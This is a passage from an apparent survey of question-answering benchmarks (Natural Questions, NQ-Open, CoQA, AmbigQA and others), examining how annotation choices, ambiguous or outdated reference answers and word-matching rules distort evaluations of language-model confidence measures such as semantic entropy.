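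| | Long-answer F1 | Short-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The annotators had the page in front of them, but they could lose points by choosing another acceptable phrase or by applying a stricter standard for what counts as an answer. Their F1 of 57.5 therefore does not mean that people get more than 40% of the questions wrong. The super-annotator does better largely because pooling annotations evens out these individual choices.

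A model can gain in the same way. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a model trained on single annotations can outperform a single annotator if it learns which responses are most common. They work out the best strategy for the simple case where everyone who answers gives the same answer. The formula above then gives a probability of one half when $p$ is about 0.31, so the model maximises its score by answering whenever it predicts that at least 31% of annotators would answer, even if most would decline.

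Models quickly reached the level of a single annotator. Asai and Choi report short-answer F1 scores of 59.3 for RikiNet and 57.4 for ETC, two systems that were close to the best as of January 2021. The human score comes from the much smaller sample with 25 annotations, so the comparison is approximate. Even equal scores would show only that the systems predict the annotators' choices about as well as another annotator does.

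### From Natural Questions to NQ-Open

Most studies of language models use NQ-Open instead of the original task. Lee and colleagues created it in 2019 to test a system that searches all of Wikipedia for evidence. They removed the pages supplied with each question and dropped questions without short answers. They also discarded answers of more than five tokens, because these often look like snippets of text instead of standard names. In the right-ventricle example, this limit would remove the long phrase about the pulmonary valve and keep "lungs".

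| | Original Natural Questions | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the system | Question and Wikipedia page | Question only |
| Required from the system | Long answer, short answer or "no answer" | Short answer |
| Reference answers | Selections on the page by one or five annotators | List of strings of up to five tokens |
| Rule for a correct answer | Two-of-five rule | Exact match with any listed string |
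| Training questions | 307,373 | 87,925 |
| Public evaluation questions | 7,830 | 3,610 |

Lee and colleagues set aside 8,757 of the 87,925 training questions for development and trained on the other 79,168. The conversion kept 29% of the original training questions but 46% of the original development questions, which became the 3,610 evaluation questions. The development share is probably higher because each development question has five annotators, any of whom might have given a short answer, while a training question has only one.

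About 35% of the original training questions (roughly 108,000) had a short answer other than "yes" or "no". NQ-Open contains 87,925 of them, so the length limit probably removed almost a fifth.

Lee and colleagues do not state how many of the five annotators had to give a short answer for an evaluation question to be included in NQ-Open. If one was enough, the dataset includes questions that have no short answer under the official rule. Such questions are more likely to have debatable reference answers.

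Each question in the training set was answered by only one annotator, while the 3,610 evaluation questions had five each. Exact match will therefore reject more correct answers when test questions are taken from the training set. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), a report partly written by creators of Natural Questions, notes that even five reference answers often fail to cover all the correct ones. NQ-Open has no equivalent of TriviaQA's Wikipedia aliases to supply other wordings.

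The list format also causes a problem when a short answer consists of several phrases that belong together, as the original dataset allows. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* gives the example "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa", with seven names as the reference answers. Exact match treats these as alternatives, so a model that names only Buffalo City Metropolitan Municipality gets full credit, while one that correctly lists all seven is marked wrong. The complete list gets a token F1 of only about 0.29, because it is compared with one name at a time.

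### Questions without their page

In the original task, the Wikipedia page paired with a question often determines what the question means. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, give the example "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics". The reference answers are 1960 and 1980, but the question could also refer to the US women's team, which won in 1998 and 2018, or to field hockey, which is also an Olympic sport. The reference answers make sense because the question came with the page on the United States men's national ice hockey team.

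NQ-Open keeps the two years as the accepted answers but removes the page. It marks the answer "2018" wrong, although nothing in the question excludes the women's team. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object that this favors systems that share the dataset's hidden assumptions. They object to tests that ignore ambiguity, not to ambiguous questions themselves, since people really ask them.

*AmbigQA* (2020) found more than one valid question-and-answer pair for over half of its development and test questions, which come from NQ-Open. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of their model's answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that 17 of the questions could not be answered without the original page or the date of the query.

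There is some evidence that the ambiguity does little harm to comparisons of accuracy. Min and colleagues had people judge eight systems' answers to newer questions collected in the same way as Natural Questions. They repeated the comparison on the 51.5% of questions that met their definition of unambiguous. Most systems scored higher on these questions, but only the second and third systems swapped places in the ranking.

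That result is less reassuring for tests of confidence. Wrong labels can lower every system's accuracy by a similar amount without changing their ranking, but AUROC depends on which individual answers are mislabeled.

Researchers who use NQ-Open with a search system can restore part of what the conversion removed. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) added the original Wikipedia pages to a collection of 21 million passages from December 2018, to reduce mismatches between the dates of the collection and the answers. The system still has to find the intended page among the others, and a closed-book model has no access to it. Dates also remain a problem. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) corrected 73 wrong or outdated answers in a set of 1,679 questions derived from AmbigQA's data.

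### Questions that always have an answer

The conversion also removed the option of correctly declining to answer, which the original dataset allowed. Every question in NQ-Open has at least one reference answer, so exact match always marks declining as wrong. A response that asks which US hockey team the user means gets the same label as an invented year.

An annotator's "no answer" applied to only one Wikipedia page, so Lee and colleagues could not simply have kept the questions with that label. Asai and Choi studied 450 such questions and found that the label covered many different cases.

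| Why the annotators found no answer | Share of the 450 questions |
|---|---|
| The question was unclear, too ambiguous or too subjective | 38% |
| A factual answer was missing from the page | 25% |
| The question needed a longer explanation | 20% |
| The annotators missed an answer on the page | 8% |
| The answer required combining several passages | 6% |
| The question rested on a false assumption | 3% |

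The factual questions would cause the most trouble in a closed-book test. One asks when the second season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The Wikipedia page did not contain the date, but Asai and Choi found elsewhere that it was September 11, 2018. A closed-book model could give this date, and a test that required it to decline would mark the correct answer wrong.

The questions with false assumptions would be more useful for testing reliability. For example, "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" has no correct answer, because the studio postponed the sixth film to 2009. A reliable model should point this out or at least assign low confidence to any film it names. NQ-Open leaves out questions that the annotators marked as having no answer, so it provides little evidence on whether models do this.

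A system can sometimes decline correctly on the original dataset without reading the page. Asai and Choi trained a model to predict from the question alone whether the page contained an answer. It was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label and 82.5% for ETC, which also read the page. Some questions can be recognised as unanswerable from their wording. For example, "which of the following would result in an snp?" refers to a list of options that the user did not include. A system can learn to recognise such questions without becoming any better at judging whether it knows an answer.

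## CoQA: conversations about a passage

Reddy and colleagues built CoQA at Stanford University to train systems that can follow a conversation about a passage. The dataset always supplies the passage, but many of its questions, such as "Who?", also depend on the conversation so far. A question in NQ-Open, by contrast, has to make sense on its own, even without the page that explained it.

### Two workers and a passage

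Reddy and colleagues took passages from seven sources: children's stories, literature, middle and high school English exams, CNN news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science articles. They chose passages that mention several people or things, because a passage about one person tends to lead to questions about only that person. The passages average 271 words. The Reddit and science passages appear only in the private test set, so the development questions that most studies use cover only the other five sources.

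For each passage, two paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then held a conversation while both could see the text. One asked the questions, and the software suggested a paraphrase if this worker typed a word from the passage. The other highlighted the part of the passage that supported the answer, which is called the rationale. The software copied the rationale into the answer box, and the worker edited it into a natural reply. This process produced 127,000 questions in 8,399 conversations, or about 15 per conversation.

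Answerers start from text copied from the passage, which keeps their answers close to its wording and limits the number of valid answers. Ignoring capitalization and punctuation, about two thirds of the answers appear word for word in the passage, and most of the others are "yes" or "no". Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, calculated that a system could reach an F1 of 97.8 by copying phrases from the passage and otherwise answering only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

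### How the questions depend on earlier turns

In one passage, Jessica is turning 80, and her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh are coming over in the afternoon. The questioner first asks who had a birthday, how old she would be, and whether she planned to have any visitors. The answer to the last question is "Yes". The next two questions are "How many?", answered "Three", and "Who?", answered "Annie, Melanie and Josh".

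Without the earlier turns, "Who?" could just as well be about whose birthday it was. "How many?" is even harder for a system that copies phrases, because the passage never gives the number of visitors. The system has to work out from the conversation that the question is about visitors, then count them across two sentences.

To measure this dependence, Reddy and colleagues picked 300 questions of one or two words and had people answer them after seeing different amounts of the conversation. They also tested their own systems on all the development questions, varying how many earlier turns the systems received.

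| Earlier turns shown | F1 of people on 300 very short questions | F1 of the best early system on all development questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 62.7 |
| One | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| Two | 85.3 | 67.2 |
| All | 86.4 | 64.5 |

People could rarely answer the short questions without the conversation, but the previous turn alone was usually enough. The system lost only 4.5 points without any history, partly because many longer questions don't need it. In a sample of 150 development questions, about 30% made sense on their own. Half contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred back to the conversation, and the remaining fifth depended on the conversation without containing such a word.

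### Four reference answers and an averaged score

Each development and test question has four reference answers: the original and three that Reddy and colleagues collected later. If the later workers had answered freely, the next question might not have fit their answers. Reddy and colleagues therefore made the task a guessing game. A worker answered the first question, saw the original answer and checked whether the two matched. For each question after that, the worker tried to guess the original answer.

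In a pilot experiment, this procedure raised human F1 by 5.4 points. Part of the gain probably comes from workers learning the original answerer's style, such as whether that person writes "80" or "She was turning 80". The final human F1 of 88.8 on the test set therefore measures agreement among people who were trying to agree. The procedure probably also makes the reference answers less varied than those of four independent readers would be.

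CoQA's main score is an average of token F1 values. A person's answer can be compared only with the other three, so comparing a model's answer with all four would give the model an advantage. Reddy and colleagues remove it by leaving out each reference answer in turn, taking the best match among the remaining three, and averaging the four results. For a model's answer $a$ and reference answers $r_1,\dots,r_4$,

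$$\mathrm{F1}_{\text{CoQA}}(a)=\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ \max_{i\neq j}\ \mathrm{F1}(a,r_i)=\tfrac34\,F_{(1)}+\tfrac14\,F_{(2)},$$

where $F_{(1)}$ and $F_{(2)}$ are the best and second-best matches. The best match is available in three of the four rounds, and the second-best takes its place in the round that leaves it out.

For example, one question is whether Jenny liked her new room, and the human answers include "she loved it" and "yes". Suppose three people wrote "yes" and one wrote "she loved it". A model scores 1 for answering "yes" and 0.75 for "she loved it", because the best match for "she loved it" is 1 and its second-best is 0. "She did" shares one word with "she loved it", for a token F1 of 0.4, and scores 0.3. "Definitely" scores 0.

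"Yes" and "she loved it" have no words in common, so the score accepts both only because the workers happened to write both. Many studies of confidence use the best match and a cutoff instead of the average. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) do this with ROUGE-L in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier version of their paper on the same method. Under their rule, "she loved it" would count as fully correct.

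A system passed the human score on Stanford NLP's official leaderboard in March 2019, and the best system there has an F1 of 90.7. As with Natural Questions, such a score mainly measures how well a system predicts the annotators' wording.

### Reading more than recall

Since the passage is supplied, most errors on CoQA are reading errors. Few questions can be answered by matching words alone. In the sample of 150 questions, only 30% shared an important word with the rationale, while 43% paraphrased it. The other 27% needed some inference, such as working out that Joey is male because the passage says "him".

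Remembered facts can still help with some passages. In a conversation about New Jersey, one question is what borders it to the north and east, and a model that has worked out what "it" refers to could answer "New York" from memory. Such questions are probably most common for the Wikipedia passages and rare for the children's stories.

Confidence measures may detect misreading less reliably than missing knowledge. Aichberger and colleagues tested seven measures on four sizes of OPT, and every measure had a lower AUROC on CoQA than on TriviaQA. The prompts and reference answers also differed between the datasets, so the type of error may not be the only cause.

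### Earlier answers are always correct

The standard CoQA prompt supplies reference answers to the earlier questions, but a chatbot in use has only its own earlier answers. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) tested SDNet, a reading system from Microsoft, on CoQA and found that its F1 fell from 76.0 to 71.6 when they replaced the reference answers with its own.

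One of their examples is a story about a girl and her dog walking in the woods. Asked how the dog felt, SDNet wrongly answered "little". The next question was "How did he feel?" When SDNet's input included the reference answer to the previous question, it correctly replied that the dog "was acting very interested". When the input included its own wrong answer instead, it replied "was thinking of turning back", which is what the girl was doing.

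The reference answer to the earlier question, "acting very interested", also revealed the answer to the next one. Supplying correct answers can therefore reveal later answers as well as stop errors from spreading.

Studies of QuAC, a similar dataset whose questioners could not see the passage, found larger effects. *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering* (Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci, 2021) tested two systems that used earlier answers. The systems' F1 fell from 63–64 to about 54 when they were given their own earlier answers instead of the correct ones, which was no better than the F1 of a similar system that ignored the history. The systems had partly learned to avoid phrases that had already been used as answers. This works well when the earlier answers are correct, but a wrong earlier answer can rule out the right phrase.

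In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) had people converse with four systems about QuAC passages and judge the answers. In automatic scoring, where the systems were given the correct answers to earlier questions, GraphFlow scored higher than a simpler system based on Google's language model BERT (64.9 to 63.2 F1). But the human judges marked more of the simpler system's answers correct (82.6% to 81.0%).

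Using the model's own answers with a fixed list of questions can also make later questions invalid. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations and found that this happened to 23% of the questions. For example, one conversation asks for a band's first song and then "How did it fare?" If the model fails to name a song, "it" refers to nothing. A realistic test needs a questioner who can react to the model's answers, and CoQA's recorded conversations do not have one.

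These systems made more mistakes than current models do, so current models would have fewer errors to carry forward. The three studies also measured accuracy but not confidence. In a real conversation, a model might be confident in a wrong answer because it fits an earlier mistake. The standard CoQA test cannot show whether a confidence measure would detect such errors.

### "Yes", "no" and "unknown"

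CoQA has more "yes" answers (11.1% of the total) than "no" answers (8.7%), so always answering "yes" gets 56% of the yes/no questions right. The weakest system that Reddy and colleagues tested tended to produce common answers regardless of the passage. Its overall F1 on the development questions was only 27.5, but it scored 69.6 on questions whose answer was "yes" and 60.2 on those whose answer was "no". These questions supplied almost half of its total score.

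When a model guesses "yes" to such a question and a confidence measure correctly gives that answer low confidence, the answer will still be right about half the time. Each correct guess then counts as a right answer with low confidence, which reduces AUROC.

Yes/no questions are also a problem for measures that compare sampled answers, because they allow only two main meanings. A simple version of semantic entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of sampled answers with meaning $k$. With ten samples, five "yes" and five "no" answers give 0.69. For an open question, seven answers that agree and three that all differ give 0.94. The measure therefore rates an even split between "yes" and "no" as more certain than an answer that the model gives 70% of the time. Reporting results for yes/no questions separately would show how much this affects the overall score.

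Only 1.3% of CoQA's questions have no answer in the passage, or roughly 100 of the 7,983 development questions. The reference answer for these is "unknown". People agreed less on them than on answerable questions, with an F1 of 72.3 against 89.9. Yatskar found five such questions in a sample of 50 passages and judged that two of them did have an answer. Five is too few to estimate an error rate, but even a moderate rate would leave few valid questions for testing. Word matching also gives no credit to "The passage doesn't say", because it has no words in common with "unknown". CoQA therefore provides little evidence on whether a model detects that information is missing.

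### Questions that share a passage

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that each question provides independent evidence, but questions about the same passage are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ about passage $c$ minus the mean score over all questions. If $n$ is the number of questions and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, then

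$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\ \sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}.$$

The added term covers every pair of questions about the same passage. It is positive when a model tends to do well on both questions or badly on both. If every passage has $m$ questions and scores within a passage have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.

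Miller did not test CoQA but reported results for two other reading datasets. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times the ordinary one. These ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1.

With CoQA's 16 questions per passage, correlations in that range would make the standard error 1.5 to 3 times as large. For a model that gets half its answers right, the 95% margin of error on accuracy would grow from 1.1 percentage points to between 1.7 and 3.3. The 7,983 questions would then give only as much precision as about 900 to 3,400 independent ones. CoQA's correlation could be at the lower end, because the model is shown the correct answers to earlier questions, which stops one mistake from causing the next.

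AUROC is not an average of question scores, so Miller's formula does not apply to it directly. Researchers can instead draw random samples of whole passages, recalculate AUROC for each sample and see how much it varies. To compare two confidence measures, they should calculate the difference in AUROC within each sample, because the same difficult passages affect both measures.

Clustered standard errors can also be unreliable in small tests (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). A study that needs only a few hundred CoQA questions can largely avoid the problem by taking each from a different passage.

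### Recent use and known faults

Researchers still use CoQA to test confidence measures. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) includes it alongside TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with models such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls CoQA widely used for this purpose and combines it with sets of questions about news articles and medical records. Determining whether CoQA is becoming less common relative to TriviaQA and Natural Questions would require a count of papers over several years.

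There is little evidence on faults in CoQA's reference answers. The largest relevant study, *Abg-CoQA* (2021), is about ambiguity. Guo, Zhang and colleagues had workers examine 8,615 CoQA questions and marked 994 (11.5%) as ambiguous. In one news story, police had named a teenage suspect but CNN had not. The question "Was he identified by name?" could be answered "yes" or "no", depending on whether it meant by the police or by CNN.

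The 11.5% is not an estimate for CoQA as a whole, because Guo and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered much worse with a shortened conversation, then showed workers only the last one or two turns. Some of these questions may be clear with the full conversation, and Guo and colleagues say that most CoQA questions are not ambiguous. The workers also often disagreed. On 68 questions that two workers judged independently, their agreement was 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

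Other reference answers go further than the passage. In one example from the CoQA paper, the question is whether the American Anthropological Association was an evolutionist organisation, and the reference answer is "Yes". The passage lists several anthropological societies, says that most were evolutionist and names the Berlin society as one exception, but it doesn't say which group the American association belonged to. A careful model might answer "yes" with low confidence or say that the passage doesn't settle the question, and the test would penalise either response.

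## Questions with several right answers or answers that change

NQ-Open includes the question "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" Two American football players have that name, and *AmbigQA* lists 69.5 sacks (tackles on the quarterback) for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for his son, Clay Matthews III. If a dataset accepts only one of these numbers, a better matching rule won't make it accept the other, because the other number is a different answer, not another wording of the same one.

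Other questions have a single reading but many right answers. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) quotes one from Natural Questions: "Three movies made from Agatha Christie's novels". Answers can also depend on the date. The right answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021.

An ambiguous question needs an answer for each interpretation, a question with several right answers needs a complete list, and a question about a changing fact needs a date. Research on these problems mostly uses Natural Questions. TriviaQA's quiz-setters usually had one answer in mind, although some of their questions have gone out of date. CoQA's answers don't change because they are based on fixed passages.

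### How AmbigQA re-annotated NQ-Open

For *AmbigQA*, paid workers searched only English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions from NQ-Open. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November 2001). For "When does the new family guy season come out?", they wrote a separate question about each of the three latest seasons before 2018.

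Two workers annotated each development and test question, and a third checked their answers unless they matched exactly. Only one worker annotated each training question, and no one checked the answers.

| Part of the re-annotated data | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
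| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

By this count, 56% of the test questions are ambiguous. The figure depends on how hard the workers searched, and a single worker probably missed some answers in the training set. The count also includes questions that are hardly ambiguous. Most people who ask when a film came out probably mean its release in cinemas. The workers also split "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?" into questions about the beach scenes, the castle and the main photography, although one reading of the original question covers all three.

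The researchers sorted 100 development questions by type, and some fell under more than one:

- 39 could refer to different events, such as a couple's informal and legal weddings in a television series.
- 27 left a detail open, such as whether to count a special episode.
- 23 could refer to different people or things, like the two footballers.
- 16 allowed different kinds of answer, such as a band or its lead singer.
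- 13 depended on time.
- 3 combined several questions.

Many of these problems become apparent only when someone looks up the answer. A classifier given only the question correctly labelled it as ambiguous or unambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label.

The new annotations also exposed errors in NQ-Open. For 29.4% of the development questions, the new answers did not include the original one. The researchers examined 50 of these cases. In 44%, the two datasets had different versions of the same answer, such as "Gerald Scarfe" and "Gerald Anthony Scarfe". In another 22%, the original answer was wrong and the new annotations were complete. For example, the NQ-Open answer for the first person inducted into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame is John Fitch, but Thomas Edison was inducted in 1973 and Fitch in 2006. If the sample is typical, such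 errors affect about 6% of the development questions, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 11 cases.

*AmbigQA* also explains that a question entered NQ-Open's evaluation set if any one of five annotators gave a short answer. A question that half of all annotators would answer therefore had a 97% chance of entering the evaluation set, compared with 50% for the training set, where each question had one annotator. For 33.9% of the evaluation questions, most of the five annotators gave no short answer.

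### Answers that go out of date

Zhang and Choi estimate that the answers to about 16.5% of NQ-Open's questions depend on when or where someone asks them. Time matters more often than place in the existing data, because annotators tend to reject questions with an unstated location. To study location, Zhang and Choi removed place names from existing questions. One resulting question, "When was the last time states were created?", has the answer 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States.

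They then tested systems trained on NQ-Open, whose answers date from about 2018, against answers that were correct in February 2021. The systems were DPR, which searched Wikipedia for evidence, and BART, which used only what it had learned in training.

| System and source of knowledge | Accuracy where the answer had not changed since 2018 (267 questions) | Accuracy where it had changed (209 questions) |
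|---|---|---|
| DPR, Wikipedia from December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| DPR, Wikipedia from February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| DPR, Wikipedia from February 2021, with further training on newer answers | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| BART, training text up to February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |

Replacing the encyclopedia recovered only a small part of the loss. DPR had apparently learned to favor evidence that matched the period of its training questions.

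Models tested on NQ-Open today are newer than its reference answers. If a model confidently and correctly names Stephen Curry as the NBA's career leader in three-pointers, but the dataset lists Ray Allen, the evaluation counts the answer as a confident error, even though the model's confidence is justified.

Of the 476 questions, 44% had new answers by early 2021. If the same share applied to all of the 16.5%, about 7% of NQ-Open's reference answers, or roughly 260 of the 3,610 in the evaluation set, were out of date by then. The true figure may have been lower, because Zhang and Choi deliberately sampled many questions with answers in tables, and those answers change more often. The number of outdated answers has probably grown since.

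Adding a date to each question is one remedy, but it can cause new errors. When Zhang and Choi added phrases such as "as of 2017" to questions with stable answers, DPR's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. The extra words probably affect current language models less. Researchers would still have to find the date when each reference answer was correct.

### Why two right answers look like missing knowledge

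For "When was the city of new york founded?", *AmbigQA* lists 1624, when the Dutch founded New Amsterdam, and 1664, when the English took control and renamed it. Suppose a model knows both dates and gives each in half of its sampled answers. The semantic entropy, this time in bits, is

$$H=-\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12\right)=1.$$

Suppose another question has only one right answer, and the model gives it half the time and a single wrong answer the other half. The entropy is again 1 bit, so entropy alone does not distinguish this case from the New York case. In the New York case the model should give both dates or ask what the user means, while here it should look up the answer. With $N$ equally likely right answers the entropy is $\log_2 N$, so a model that gives eight right answers equally often can look more uncertain than one that is guessing between two.

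Researchers often call uncertainty from missing knowledge "model" or "epistemic" uncertainty, and uncertainty from the question itself "data" or "aleatoric" uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures their combined effect on the model's answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such measures capture only how consistent the answers are. A model that always repeats the same mistake has a semantic entropy of zero.

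Suppose a model gives 80 right answers with an entropy of 0 and 20 wrong answers with an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy separates the two groups perfectly, so AUROC is 1. Now add 20 questions like the one about New York, on which the model gives a right answer with an entropy of 1 bit. If the dataset accepts both dates, 20 of the 100 right answers tie with the wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

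If the dataset accepts only one date, it will mark about half of the 20 answers wrong. Of the 90 answers marked right, 10 then have the same entropy as those marked wrong and 80 have lower entropy, so AUROC is (80 + 10 × 0.5)/90, or 0.94. The score rises because high entropy now predicts which correct answers are marked wrong. An incomplete answer list can therefore hide entropy's failure to distinguish questions with several right answers from questions the model gets wrong.

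A target distribution over the right answers would separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If $p^*$ is the target and $p$ is the model's distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from the target:

$$D(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_a p^*(a)\log_2\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}.$$

In the New York case, a target of one half for each date matches the model's distribution, so the divergence is 0. In the case with one right answer, the target gives that answer a probability of 1 and the model gives it one half, so the divergence is 1 bit. Choosing the target is difficult because people who ask about New York may not want the two dates equally often.

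### Experiments with several answers and several readings

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, used GPT-4 to rewrite questions from Natural Questions so that each clearly asks for several answers, then checked the results by hand. One asks for the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. They obtained 592 questions with an average of 4.5 answers, added 50 with much longer lists, and compared them with 1,288 single-answer questions from NQ-Open. (The full dataset also covers mathematics and commonsense reasoning.)

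All three main types of confidence measure did worse on questions with several answers. Average AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.682 for the entropy of each answer's first token, from 0.652 to 0.619 for the model's stated confidence, and from 0.810 to 0.788 for agreement between five samples. As the number of right answers grew, the probability of the top choice fell, but the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same. This would be expected if the model divides its probability among answers it knows.

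The small drop for agreement should be interpreted cautiously, because the prompt asked for all the answers at once. A model that knows all the judges can give the same list every time, but if asked for just one, it may name a different judge in each sample. The single-answer questions also covered different subjects and may have differed in difficulty.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on the data from *AmbigQA*. The AUROC of entropy fell only from 0.786 for single-answer questions to 0.762 for questions with several answers, while on their own questions it fell from 0.810 to 0.701. They attribute the difference to the model's tendency to choose one reading of an ambiguous question and ignore the others. An even split, as in the New York example, may therefore be uncommon for ambiguous questions.

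*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares these situations more directly, using 539 sets of three related questions based on Natural Questions material from Yang and colleagues. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a detail the model would need to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected each one.

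The researchers tested 16 measures on five models. In the ambiguous condition, they mixed the incomplete questions with the single-answer ones and counted any definite answer to an incomplete question as wrong. The table gives AUROC for two of the measures.

| Model | Measure | Single answer | Any of several answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
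| | Stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.723 | 0.676 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.793 | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.819 | 0.519 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4.1 | Semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
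| | Stated confidence | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |

On questions with several right answers, scores fell most for the two strongest models. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one of the answers and repeat it, while a larger model knows several and alternates between them. If so, the problem will grow as models learn more. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions, so its scores are imprecise, but that alone can't explain a fall from 0.921 to 0.625. The division of probability among several right answers doesn't obviously explain the fall either, because the model was judging one finished answer.

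Ambiguity had the opposite effect on the uncertainty values. The models usually chose one interpretation, and their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. This is partly because the prompt allowed only a short answer, so the results are weak evidence of how often the models would ask for clarification in an ordinary conversation.

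The study also tested five measures on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and all five did worse when questions had several answers or lacked a detail. It cites Tomov and colleagues, who added answer distributions to the *AmbigQA* and *MAQA* questions and found that uncertainty measures can perform almost at random when the uncertainty comes from the question.

Another approach is to ask the model why it is uncertain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions from other datasets. Each model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question had no unique answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was clear but too hard. The researchers used F1 to score how well each model recognised each kind of uncertainty. For model uncertainty, they used the answerable questions that each model had failed to answer correctly.

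Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on questions that required factual knowledge, but it scored 72.0 for recognising faulty questions and only 29.0 for recognising its own limits. GPT-4o answered far fewer questions correctly but scored 78.2 and 66.6 respectively. Knowing more facts evidently does not guarantee that a model can tell why it is uncertain. However, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, so a model could partly tell them apart by their style. Many of the unanswerable questions also have no known answer, unlike the question about Clay Matthews.

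### Whether to remove these questions

Removing these questions makes sense if the aim is to test whether a confidence measure detects missing knowledge. The main objection is that people do ask them. Yang and colleagues argue that single-answer tests leave out a kind of uncertainty that is common in users' queries, so results from these tests may not hold in practice. People often search for things they know little about, and someone who knew that there were two Clay Matthewses would probably have said which one they meant.

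The objection is sound, but a test that uses realistic questions should also mark the answers realistically. Exact match gives no credit to a model that states both players' totals or asks which player the user means.

Some datasets allow better marking. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with its possible answers and a clarification question that the system could ask the user. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the clarification questions, and people revised them where necessary. Questions with very many right answers remain difficult to mark. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* treats them as unambiguous but leaves them out when scoring the quality of responses, because no finite list can cover every valid answer.

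Removing questions with several answers or readings also makes the test smaller, since only about 880 of the 2,004 re-annotated test questions have a single answer. For a model that gets half of those 880 right, the margin of error on accuracy is 3.3 percentage points, twice that of the full NQ-Open evaluation set. Researchers can instead keep all the questions and report AUROC separately for those with one answer, several answers and several readings. They would still need to correct or remove outdated reference answers, which don't make a test more realistic.

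## Labelling answers by matching words

Even when a question has one stable answer, a correct response can be marked incorrect because the model may word it differently from the dataset. The traditional word-matching rules also often give the same answer different labels.

### Four rules applied to four answers

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about when the computer game *Amnesia: The Dark Descent* came out. The reference answer is "8 September 2010". Exact match accepts only this wording, and token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, including a full sentence.

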